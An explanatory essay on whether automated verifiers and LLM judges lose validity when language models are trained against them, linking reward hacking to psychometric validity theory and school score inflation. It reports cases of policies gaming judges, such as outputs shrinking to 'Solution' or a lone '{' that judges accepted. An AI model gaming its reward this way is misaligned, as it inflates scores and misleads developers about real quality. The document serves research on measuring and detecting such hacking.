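# Do automated verifiers lose validity when models are trained against them?

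## Verifiers, training rewards and the idea of test validity

An automated verifier is a program or model that scores another model's answers or reasoning. Developers use verifiers to measure language models and, increasingly, to train them, with the scores serving as a reward that training increases. This can make the scores a less valid measure. Schools have long had a similar problem with exams, whose scores can be a good guide to what pupils know until somebody has a stake in raising them.

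*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model kept earning rewards after it had stopped solving problems. A second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes, which earned a reward of 1, or no, which earned 0. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model wrote only "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge still returned yes. Zhao and colleagues then tested the single word "Solution" on the same judge across GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and the judge accepted it 90.5% of the time. An output that a verifier accepts although it is wrong or unsound is called a false positive.

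The judge did well on the usual check, which is agreement with human graders. Five authors marked 500 ordinary answers by hand, and the judge's verdicts agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Those answers came from a model instructed to solve the problems, so presumably few or none consisted of only a heading. The check showed that the judge graded ordinary answers well, but training then led the model to produce a different kind of answer.

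### What a verifier receives

A verifier can score only the information it receives, and the main kinds of verifier receive different information. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four kinds. For one set of factual questions, an exact-match rule checks whether the final answer matches the reference character for character. For mathematics, Math-Verify also checks only the final answer, but accepts any expression equivalent to the reference. For short programming exercises, the verifier runs the program and accepts it if it passes every test case, regardless of how the code is written. For the remaining questions, a small language model judges the answer. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the model's reasoning, which the designers withheld to keep it from biasing the verdict.

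Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, audited one by hand on 200 responses and found five disagreements, all correct answers that the checker had rejected because the model had not put them in the required box. On VerifyBench, a benchmark of human-labelled answers, Zhao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67% for Math-Verify and 94% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that had rewarded "Solution". That gap is why developers use model judges, especially for free-text answers. A model judge's errors can also depend heavily on its input. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference, the Qwen judge's average acceptance of ten empty responses on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero.

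Many tasks have no reference answer. For these, a judge can score each criterion in a rubric separately, and a formula then combines the scores into one reward, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what a software environment will return next. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the rubric score is the mean multiplied by five. Some of the data also comes with checking code that gives 0 or 25, and the project mixes rubric and code at nine to one. Its developers describe the code as an anchor against reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the work.

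Other verifiers check the reasoning itself. A step-level verifier scores each step of a solution. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every line follows by the rules from what came before, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. A learned verifier is any verifier that is a trained model, whether it scores steps, answers or rubric criteria. Its errors come from its data and training.

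Parts of a model's output that the verifier does not score can drift during training. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the judge never received the model's hidden reasoning, and the length of that reasoning drifted. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar case in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained only with rule-based rewards. Its output began to mix languages, which those rewards did not discourage.

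### How the score becomes a training signal

Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model being trained is called the policy. It is best thought of as a probability distribution over the outputs it might give to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities.

A common algorithm for this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, and the runs of Lyu and colleagues show it at a small scale. At each step the program draws 32 problems and the policy writes eight responses to each. The judge marks every response 1 or 0. Within each group of eight, the algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each response's mark and divides by the group's standard deviation:

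advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It adjusts the policy to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, then draws new problems. Their runs lasted 300 steps, or 76,800 responses.

Because of the division, a rare success moves the policy much more than a common one. If the judge accepts one response out of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5, whereas if it accepts six, each gets only about 0.5. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports having to discard 35–49% of the groups scored by its pass-or-fail verifier for this reason. The advantage depends only on the judge's verdicts, not on whether the response was good, so if the only accepted response is the word "Solution", it still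 gets about 2.5.

Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a verifier's scores and requires no training. The policy generates N outputs for the same prompt, and the program keeps the one the verifier scores highest. This still selects for outputs that score well on the verifier, and the selection gets stronger as N grows.

Both methods apply optimization pressure, meaning that they push outputs toward high scores. Researchers often measure how far the outputs have shifted by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the new distribution of outputs and the starting one. Each output the trained policy produces has a ratio, its probability now divided by its probability before training, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over those outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour outputs it once rarely produced. In Zhao and colleagues'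 collapsed run, it surged as the responses shrank. Many training recipes penalize KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point, but Lyu and colleagues left the penalty out.

KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved from its starting point. A policy also moves when it learns to solve hard problems, so we can't distinguish that case from the collapse by KL divergence alone.

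### Validity belongs to an interpretation

What went wrong with the judge is a problem of validity, a term from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. In everyday use, a test is valid if it measures what its makers designed it to measure, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, apply roughly that definition to AI systems. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, rejects it. He writes that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of the meaning of its scores, and that it is a judgment about how well evidence and theory support a particular reading of those scores and the actions people base on it. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, belongs to the same line of thought, which treats validation as an argument in which evaluators state each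 claim that leads from the score to its use, then look for evidence on each. Some theorists still treat validity as a property of the test itself, but Messick and Kane's view now dominates the field.

A mathematics exam may be good evidence that a pupil is ready for an advanced course but no evidence about the pupil's teacher. Similarly, a judge's scores may work well for comparing two finished models on ordinary answers, but that doesn't show that they will work as a reward. For that, the judge must also reject kinds of bad output that the policy still rarely produces. Which of two judges is better can therefore depend on how the scores will be used. One judge that Lyu and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 0.979 before training began, compared with 0.933 for the model it was built from, but it accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the older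 model.

The attribute that test scores are meant to reflect is called the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) brought the term "construct validity" into general use for attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. For a verifier of reasoning, the construct is the soundness of the reasoning and the correctness of its result, or true quality for short. The construct is distinct from the particular tasks in the test.

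Messick describes two ways in which scores fail to measure their construct, and says both occur in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out important parts of the construct. A reading exam with only one type of passage has this problem. So does a verifier that checks only the final answer, because it gives full marks to an unsound argument that reaches the right number.

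Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct raises or lowers scores. Hard wording in a science exam lowers the marks of weak readers who know the science, much as the rule-based checker marked down correct answers that stood outside the box. Messick calls the opposite case "easiness", as when a pupil who already knows the text in a comprehension exam gets marks for familiarity. Similarly, the judge rewarded "Thought process:", a surface feature that often accompanies good answers. Length, tidy formatting and a confident tone can also raise scores in this way.

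What counts as irrelevant depends on how one defines the construct, and Messick calls the matter "tricky and contentious". He points out that skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of what a test of broader mathematical competence should measure. A developer who wants readable solutions may properly reward clear layout, but a rise in scores that comes from layout is not evidence of better reasoning.

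A verifier can be consistent without being valid. A rule-based checker returns the same verdict every time, and a panel of judges may agree on every item, even if the scores measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an airline-booking benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

### Why a reward changes the picture

A mathematics exam uses perhaps forty questions to represent several years of work. The questions matter only because a pupil who can answer them can probably answer the thousands of others that the examiner might have set. Test suites and judges' verdicts depend on the same inference. A test suite uses a handful of inputs to represent every input the program may meet, and a judge relies on a few visible features of a response to assess the quality of the whole.

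Small samples of this kind are imperfect, but their flaws usually do little harm as long as nobody gains from the score. Pupils have no reason to study the forty questions and neglect the rest. Once a reward depends on the score, people can direct their effort at the sample itself, and the score becomes a less reliable guide to performance across the domain. The score can then rise more than the attribute it is meant to measure, which education researchers call score inflation.

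Two social scientists stated the general rule in the 1970s. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching but lose that value when the scores become the goal of the teaching. Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He had noticed that monetary relationships broke down worst for the measures chosen as targets. He says he meant the remark as a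 joke, in an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018).

Campbell was writing about people whose salaries and careers were at stake. A policy under training needs no such motive to exploit a verifier. It produces varied outputs, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable, whether they score well because they are correct or because the verifier is flawed. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) still compares AI benchmarks that have become targets with coaching and teaching to the test. The comparison is fair for scores, because in both cases a rise may reflect adaptation to the test's format.

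Neither law predicts how quickly an indicator loses validity or which indicators will hold up. Experiments with language models have also produced mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports policies that earned ever higher rewards from the judge used in training while a stronger judge began to give them lower scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. Three questions therefore need empirical answers: whether a verifier's score still tracks true reasoning quality once a model is trained to raise that score, what mechanisms weaken the relation where it does weaken, and how developers can measure the weakening during training.

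## What it means for validity to erode: levels, rankings and gains

A verifier's score can become a less valid measure of quality in three ways. The same score may come to indicate a different level of quality, so that work that used to average 7 out of 10 now averages 8. The score may stop ranking outputs correctly, so that the worse of two answers gets the higher score. Or a rise in the score may no longer reflect a rise in quality. A verifier can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others.

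Developers often check for erosion using only the correlation between the verifier's scores and those of a grader they trust more. Correlation depends on how outputs compare with one another, so it can miss a change in the level of the scores or in how much a gain is worth. It can also fall when the verifier is working exactly as before.

### A score with three ingredients

Suppose that the score of each output is a sum:

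V = Q + F + e

Q is the output's true quality, F is the part of the score that comes from an irrelevant feature the verifier rewards, such as a confident tone, and e is noise. F and e both make the score less accurate, but of the two, a policy can learn to increase only F, because no consistent behaviour increases e.

Suppose that before training the three vary independently from one output to the next, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25. V then has a variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22. Because the other two are independent of Q, the covariance of V and Q is just the variance of Q, which is 1, and their correlation is 1 / (1 × 1.22) = 0.82. Training could change the outputs in several ways.

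In case A, every output gains one unit of F because the policy has learned to sound confident everywhere. The average score rises by one unit, or 0.82 standard deviations, but quality does not change. The differences between outputs also stay the same, so the correlation is still 0.82.

In case B, the variance of F rises to 1, because some outputs now use the feature heavily and others don't. The variance of V becomes 2.25 and the correlation falls to 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

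In case C, the policy has become uniformly good without exploiting the verifier, so the variance of Q shrinks to 0.25. The covariance of V and Q is now 0.25, their standard deviations are 0.87 and 0.5, and their correlation is 0.58.

In case D, the policy raises F in ways that lower Q. Under a length limit, for instance, reassuring phrases leave less room for checking the algebra. Let Q and F each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of −0.6. The variance of V is then 1 + 1 + 0.25 − 1.2 = 1.05, its covariance with Q is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the correlation between V and Q is 0.39.

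If all these quantities are normally distributed, the correlation also determines how often the verifier prefers the better of two random outputs. The last column below gives the average quality lost, in units of Q, by taking the verifier's choice instead of the better output.

| Case | Correlation of V with Q | Verifier prefers the better output | Average quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.82 | 80% | 0.10 |
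| A: every output gains F | 0.82 | 80% | 0.10 |
| B: F varies more | 0.67 | 73% | 0.19 |
| C: outputs uniformly good | 0.58 | 70% | 0.12 |
| D: F replaces Q | 0.39 | 63% | 0.34 |

Case C has a lower correlation than case B, but its mistakes do less harm because the outputs are now so alike that picking the wrong one hardly matters. Suppose average quality in case C rose by one unit as the policy improved. The average score then rises by one unit in both A and C, but the whole rise is real in C and spurious in A. A developer who watched only the correlation would worry about C but not about A.

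Training can also pass through something like case B before ending in case A. Suppose a trick adds one unit to the score of any output that uses it. The correlation falls to 0.76 when half the outputs use the trick, independently of their quality, and returns to 0.82 when all of them do. A correlation that dips and recovers may therefore mean that an exploit has spread to every output.

### Range restriction

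Psychometricians call the effect in case C range restriction. A correlation shrinks when the people or outputs in a sample vary less than those in the wider group, even if the test works equally well for both. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, retell an example from the Second World War, when 1,036 soldiers entered pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. Every test predicted success in the full group. Among the trainees who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war, some tests had no significant correlation with success and one had a negative correlation.

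Selecting outputs by verifier score has the same effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring half of the outputs from before training lowers the correlation from 0.82 to 0.65, although the outputs and their scores are unchanged. The resulting correlation is slightly lower than in case B, where the policy really had begun to exploit the verifier.

The usual correction asks what the correlation would be if the spread had stayed wide. Let k be the standard deviation in the wider group divided by that in the narrower one:

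corrected r = r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

In case C the standard deviation of Q fell from 1 to 0.5, so k is 2 and the correction raises the correlation from 0.58 back to 0.82. In cases B and D the spread of Q did not change, so k is 1 and the correlations stay at 0.67 and 0.39. The correction therefore separates the harmless fall from the other two. To apply it, a developer needs the spread of true quality, which requires scores from a trusted grader at both points in training. The spread of V is easier to get, but using it here would give the wrong answer. The corrected correlation for case C would be 0.71, and the one for case B would be 0.59, which is further from 0.82 than the uncorrected 0.67.

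Which variable's spread to use depends on how the range narrowed. The top-scoring half of the outputs was selected on V, so using the spread of V does restore 0.82. Training is less straightforward, because optimizing V changes Q and F together and produces outputs that the old policy almost never wrote.

The formula for correcting range restriction is exact when the two variables are linearly related with even scatter and selection depends on only one of them. Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested the formula when both conditions fail. Using test data from 913 schoolchildren, they built six data sets that broke the first condition, then broke the second by selecting pupils partly or wholly on a second test. With 70% of pupils selected, errors reached 37%, but the corrected correlation was still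 closer to the truth than the raw one in five of the six data sets. In the sixth, where the relation grew steeper and the scatter smaller towards the top, correction usually made the estimate less accurate. Verifiers with a maximum score may well have uneven scatter near the top, so a corrected correlation is best read alongside the raw one.

The correction also depends on which wider group is used. Carretta and Ree give the example of a law school estimating how well an admissions test predicts its students' grades. It should correct to the spread among its own applicants, because it will choose between them, and national figures would probably overcorrect. A verifier's correlation likewise depends on the population of outputs. If a benchmark mixes answers from weak and strong models, so that Q has a standard deviation of 2, the verifier that had a correlation of 0.82 before training will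 have one of 0.94 on the benchmark, without ranking any one policy's answers better.

Pass-or-fail verifiers behave the same way. Consider a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, regardless of their source. When half the policy's answers are correct, the judge's agreement with the truth, measured by Cohen's kappa, is 0.85. When 95% are correct, kappa drops to 0.61, while the judge's plain accuracy rises from 92.5% to almost 95%. The two error rates, measured separately on correct and wrong answers, stay the same, so they are better to track during a training run. If the false-positive rate rises, the policy is producing a kind of wrong answer that the judge is worse at rejecting.

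### Within one checkpoint and across several

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy at some point in training. A developer can correlate V with Q over many outputs from one checkpoint, or can average V and Q over each checkpoint's outputs and correlate the averages across checkpoints. Either correlation can be high when the other is low. In the invented run below, the outputs of every checkpoint vary as they did before training, so the correlation within each one is 0.82.

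| Checkpoint | Average Q | Average F | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Across the five checkpoints, the correlation between average score and average quality is exactly zero. The verifier still ranks outputs from checkpoint 5 well, but its scores are useless for deciding whether checkpoint 5 is better than checkpoint 1.

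A high correlation across checkpoints is also weak evidence of validity, since any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. If average quality rose by 0.1 at each checkpoint and the average score by 0.5, the correlation would be 1, but only a fifth of the rise in score would reflect a rise in true quality. This fraction is the validity of gains. In the run in the table, it is 60% from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 3 and zero from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 5.

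Education researchers have argued over the same distinction. *Testing High Stakes Tests* (Greene, 2003), a study from the Manhattan Institute think tank, compared schools' results on state or district tests that carried consequences with their results on tests that carried few. In Columbia, Missouri, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.82 for levels and −0.14 for year-to-year gains. In Blue Valley, Kansas, the figures were 0.53 and 0.12. Jay Greene, the lead author, took the agreement on levels as evidence against the charge that schools were teaching to the test. *High-Stakes Tests Called Accurate Gauge of Performance* (Viadero, 2003) reports the objections. Gene Glass of Arizona State University pointed out that average scores will correlate anyway because pupils are sorted into rich and poor schools, and Daniel Koretz of Harvard replied that the dispute was about whether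 the gains meant anything.

The critics were right about levels, but the low correlations between gains don't prove inflation. Suppose that schools' true averages have a variance of 1, that each test adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25 every year, and that schools' real improvements have a variance of 0.1. With no inflation, the levels on two tests then correlate at 0.80. A gain is the difference between two noisy scores, so its noise has a variance of 0.5, and the gains correlate at only 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17. If every school inflated its scores by the same amount, the correlation between gains would not change. Detecting inflation therefore requires comparing the average gains on the two tests.

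### Which meaning matters for which decision

GRPO depends on how the verifier ranks responses to the same prompt. In case A, the extra unit of F raises each response's score and the group average by the same amount, so it cancels out and leaves the training signal unchanged. Case D damages the signal because the verifier's rankings within a prompt have become much less reliable.

A correlation pooled over many prompts can hide this. Suppose that differences in difficulty between prompts shift Q and V together, with a variance of 3. If the responses to each prompt look like case D, the correlation within a prompt is 0.39, but the pooled correlation is 0.84. Most of the pooled correlation comes from the verifier giving higher scores on easy prompts, and GRPO removes that difference by subtracting each prompt's mean score.

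Case C is a problem for this kind of training, even though it reveals no fault in the verifier. Before training, Q accounts for two-thirds of the variance in V and F for one-sixth. In case C, Q, F and noise account for a third each. Because the group's standard deviation has also shrunk, an extra unit of F now raises the advantage by 1.15, up from 0.82. A policy that has nearly mastered its prompts therefore has less to gain from quality and relatively more from the irrelevant feature.

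When to stop training depends on gains. In the run in the table, the developer should stop at checkpoint 3, because the score then rises by another full unit while quality falls by 0.6. The developer could not detect this from the correlation within each checkpoint. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, concluded that traditional validation methods are inadequate for judging gains on high-stakes tests and proposed a separate framework.

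Two graders' gains in standard deviations can differ even when neither gain is inflated. When Q alone rises by one unit, quality improves by one standard deviation but V rises by only 0.82 of its standard deviations, because noise and F widen the spread of V. Comparing pass rates on the same outputs avoids part of this problem, but a judge's error rates still affect how much its pass rate changes.

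Published results depend on levels. In case A, the reported average score overstates quality by a full unit. Comparing two policies that picked up the feature to the same degree would still be fair, but comparing a policy trained against the verifier with one that wasn't would favour the trained one.

### Reward hacking as a lost correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a formal definition of reward hacking that applies only when the proxy, meaning the reward used in training, correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, usually the policy before training. This requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable. For example, training a policy on the true reward with its sign reversed would lower quality, but few people would call the result hacking.

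One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the cars drive roughly as people do. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation measured on ordinary driving did not reveal this failure.

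Laidlaw and colleagues say hacking happens through a breakdown of the correlation, but their formal test is whether a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward, on average, than the base policy. Under an earlier definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which is a much harder condition to meet. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the newer definition and notes that it is less strict, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also builds on it.

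The formal test gives these verdicts on the four cases:

- Case A is not hacking. Average quality equals that of the base policy, even though the whole gain in score is spurious.
- Case B is not hacking either, as long as the wider spread of F leaves average quality alone. The correlation has dropped all the same.
- Case C is the opposite of hacking, since quality rose, and here too the correlation dropped.
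- Case D is hacking only if the trade pulled average quality below its starting point, which variances and covariances cannot settle.

Even in case D, the correlation is positive, at 0.39, so picking the higher-scoring of two outputs still yields better work on average. With the variance of Q at 1, selecting for high scores would lower quality only if the covariance of Q and F fell below −1.

A lost correlation and hacking in this formal sense are thus separate findings, and neither is the same as inflation. The base policy is also a lenient standard. Checkpoint 5 in the invented run has gained two units of score and no quality, yet it does not count as hacking because its quality is back at its starting level, not below it. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this threshold so that mediocre results would not count as hacking. It can show whether the developer would have been better off not training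 at all, but not whether the gains are real.

The starting correlation does support a guarantee if the policy stays close to the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × (score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations of the base policy's outputs, and r is the correlation over those outputs. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the outputs have shifted. It penalizes making rare outputs common much more heavily than KL divergence does. With r at 0.82 and normal distributions, a one-unit rise in score that comes entirely from Q gives a χ² of 1.7. The theorem then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.07, far below the actual gain of 1. When the same rise comes entirely from F, as in case A, the policy has to move two standard deviations along a feature that used to vary little. χ² is then about 54 and the lower bound is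 −4.2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any true gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, with a small learned verifier as the proxy and a larger one standing in for the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger verifier. Training on the proxy with no penalty for moving away from the base policy lowered the score to 9.16, while the best runs with a penalty reached 16.81 using KL divergence and 16.94 using χ². The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between repeated KL runs. The larger verifier is also an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. They found that enough optimization pressure could exploit it too, so they did not train a policy on it for comparison.

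## Score inflation in high-stakes school testing

Schools have the longest record of what happens to a score when it carries consequences. Since about 1990, researchers have compared pupils' gains on high-stakes tests with their gains on tests that have few or no consequences. In 1951, before Campbell's law was formulated, E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardized achievement tests, warned that wide and continued use of a test would itself weaken the correlation between its scores and the goals of teaching. Koretz (2015) quotes the warning in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* and notes that scores had few consequences for anyone when Lindquist gave it.

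### What teachers do when scores count

Koretz sorts teachers' responses to pressure by how they affect the meaning of scores. Teachers may spend more time on instruction, work harder or find better methods. All three raise achievement, at least up to a point, and scores rise with it. At the other extreme, some teachers cheat, which raises scores without raising achievement. Reallocation and coaching are harder to judge, and a conscientious teacher may do either.

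Reallocation means moving time and effort towards the content of the test. Moving time within mathematics towards the tested topics can make pupils' mathematics scores misleading. Taking hours from music to teach more mathematics doesn't have this effect, though it may be bad for pupils.

Suppose a mathematics course has ten equally important topics, and the state test covers the same six every year. Pupils can initially answer half the questions on any topic. Their teacher then shifts time from the four untested topics to the six tested ones, and pupils' success rises to 70% on the tested topics and falls to 40% on the others. The test score goes up by 20 percentage points, but success over the whole course rises by only 8, from 50% to 58% (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58). The validity of gains is therefore 8/20, or 40%, even though the pupils learned everything they got marks for.

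Koretz describes the problem by giving each element of performance two weights. The test weight is how strongly the element affects the score, and the inference weight is how much it matters for the conclusion people want to draw. In the example, each neglected topic has a test weight of zero and an inference weight of one tenth. Reallocation can also be an improvement if the tested topics had been getting too little time.

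Coaching, in Koretz's narrower sense, targets elements with little or no inference weight, such as the format of the questions or details of the scoring rules. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests advised pupils to memorize the most common whole-number sides of right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who does so can get the mark without being able to use Pythagoras's theorem. Coaching therefore makes the score wrong even for the topic in the question, whereas reallocation makes it misleading only for the subject as a whole. If coaching added another five points to the score in the example, the gain would be 25 points, of which 8 would still be real. The word "Solution", which was enough to pass the judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, also had no inference weight but a very large test weight.

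Coaching has a legitimate use. If a test's format is so unfamiliar that pupils who know the material lose marks, practising the format makes their scores more accurate.

### Predictable questions and the limits of alignment

Reallocation and coaching raise scores only if teachers can predict what the next test will contain, and often they can. Koretz describes an analysis of New York and Massachusetts mathematics tests that he did with Rebecca Holcombe and Jennifer Jennings. Over three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered only 58% of the state's standards, the official list of what pupils should learn. One algebra standard, on the angles that parallel lines form, came up six times in four years, while another, on representing numerical information in several ways, never came up.

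The questions on a given standard also resembled one another. New York's standard on percentages listed tax, commission, interest and several other uses. Over five years the test included twelve questions on it, and eleven gave an amount and a percentage, then asked for either the product or the new total. On scientific notation, four out of five questions showed four numbers and asked for the largest. A pupil can answer those by picking the biggest exponent and, if those tie, the biggest number in front, without knowing what either means. Jennings and Jonathan Bearak later found that scores rose more on content that had been heavily weighted in earlier years.

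Test makers have reasons to reuse similar questions. Adapting an old question costs less than writing a new one, and unfamiliar questions on a high-stakes test bring protests from parents and teachers. Similar questions also make comparisons between years less noisy. Koretz accepts that last benefit but thinks it doesn't justify the result, which is "more precise but often badly misleading estimates of achievement". Verifiers are usually more predictable than an exam, since the same judge with the same instructions scores every response in a training run.

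A popular remedy is to align the test with the curriculum, so that teaching to one means teaching the other. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that alignment alone doesn't protect against inflation. A well-aligned test covers only material in the curriculum, but it can still leave out much of that material and ask about the rest in the same way every year. The six tested topics in the example could all come from the curriculum. People also want to draw conclusions beyond any one curriculum. In his 2015 paper, Koretz imagines an employer in the Washington suburbs who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three jurisdictions may have different standards, but the employer expects the same mathematics from everyone hired.

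### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reported the first direct measurement of score inflation, from an unnamed large, poor urban district. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. Teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores, although they faced no formal sanctions. In 1990 the researchers randomly divided a sample of schools into groups and gave each group a different extra test. In one group, 840 third-graders in 36 schools took the discarded Test C.

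The table gives the median school's result in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national average for third-graders in spring, and 0.1 is one month of schooling.

| Subject | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when Test B replaced Test C, and had recovered by 1990. The fall is weak evidence on its own, because it could reflect both pupils' unfamiliarity with Test B and its national averages, which were seven years more recent and harder to reach. To avoid the problem with the averages, the researchers gave Test C again and scored it against the same averages as in 1986. Scores were four months lower than in that year.

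In 1987, when teachers had had little time to prepare students for Test B, the median school scored 3.7 on it. By 1990, the Test B score published by the district had risen by six months, but the median school still scored 3.7 on Test C when that test was rescored against newer averages. The median school therefore performed at about the national average both times it took a test it had not prepared for.

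Schools also varied widely around the median. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Only five did better on Test C, by about three months at most. Changes in the pupil population can't explain the overall decline on Test C, because the typical school's ethnic mix barely changed.

The reading results were less consistent. Reading scores never recovered from the change of test, and after the researchers adjusted for the newer averages, the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990. They also wrote an alternate test that covered the same content as Test B but used open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with several right answers. Because these formats are harder, the researchers calibrated the alternate test in two other districts, one with low-stakes testing and one that didn't use Test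 B. In the original district, pupils' average rank was lower on the alternate test than on Test B, at the 46th percentile rather than the 61st in mathematics and the 35th rather than the 42nd in reading.

The researchers had also worried that pupils might not try on tests that didn't count, so a few weeks after the official test they gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style. The results matched to within two percentile points. Low effort or earlier coaching on the exact official questions would have lowered scores on the parallel form, but practice from the first sitting could have masked either effect, and the researchers couldn't separate the three. Still, the simplest reading is that the preparation carried over to any test built like Test B but not to tests built differently.

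### Kentucky and Texas against a national test

During the 1990s, more states began to reward or penalize schools for their test scores. Researchers could check those scores against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes in each state. Each pupil answers only some of the questions in a large pool, and NAEP produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so schools have little reason to prepare for it. Studies of score inflation therefore usually use NAEP as the audit measure, which is a second measure of the same construct that nobody has a stake in raising.

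Scores on Kentucky's testing programme, KIRIS, rose much more than the state's NAEP scores, even though the programme's design should have made scores hard to inflate. The state legislature required the tests to reflect NAEP's frameworks, and they relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks instead of multiple choice. According to Koretz, fourth-grade reading scores rose within two years by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. Koretz and Sheila Barron's RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), found that after three years, mathematics gains in fourth and eighth grade were about four times as large on KIRIS as on NAEP. Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the early gains much more to test preparation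 and familiarity with the tests than to better knowledge or skills.

Kentucky saw some real improvement, as its fourth-grade reading scores also rose on NAEP between 1994 and 1998. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the rise held up after a researcher examined whether leaving out pupils with disabilities had exaggerated it.

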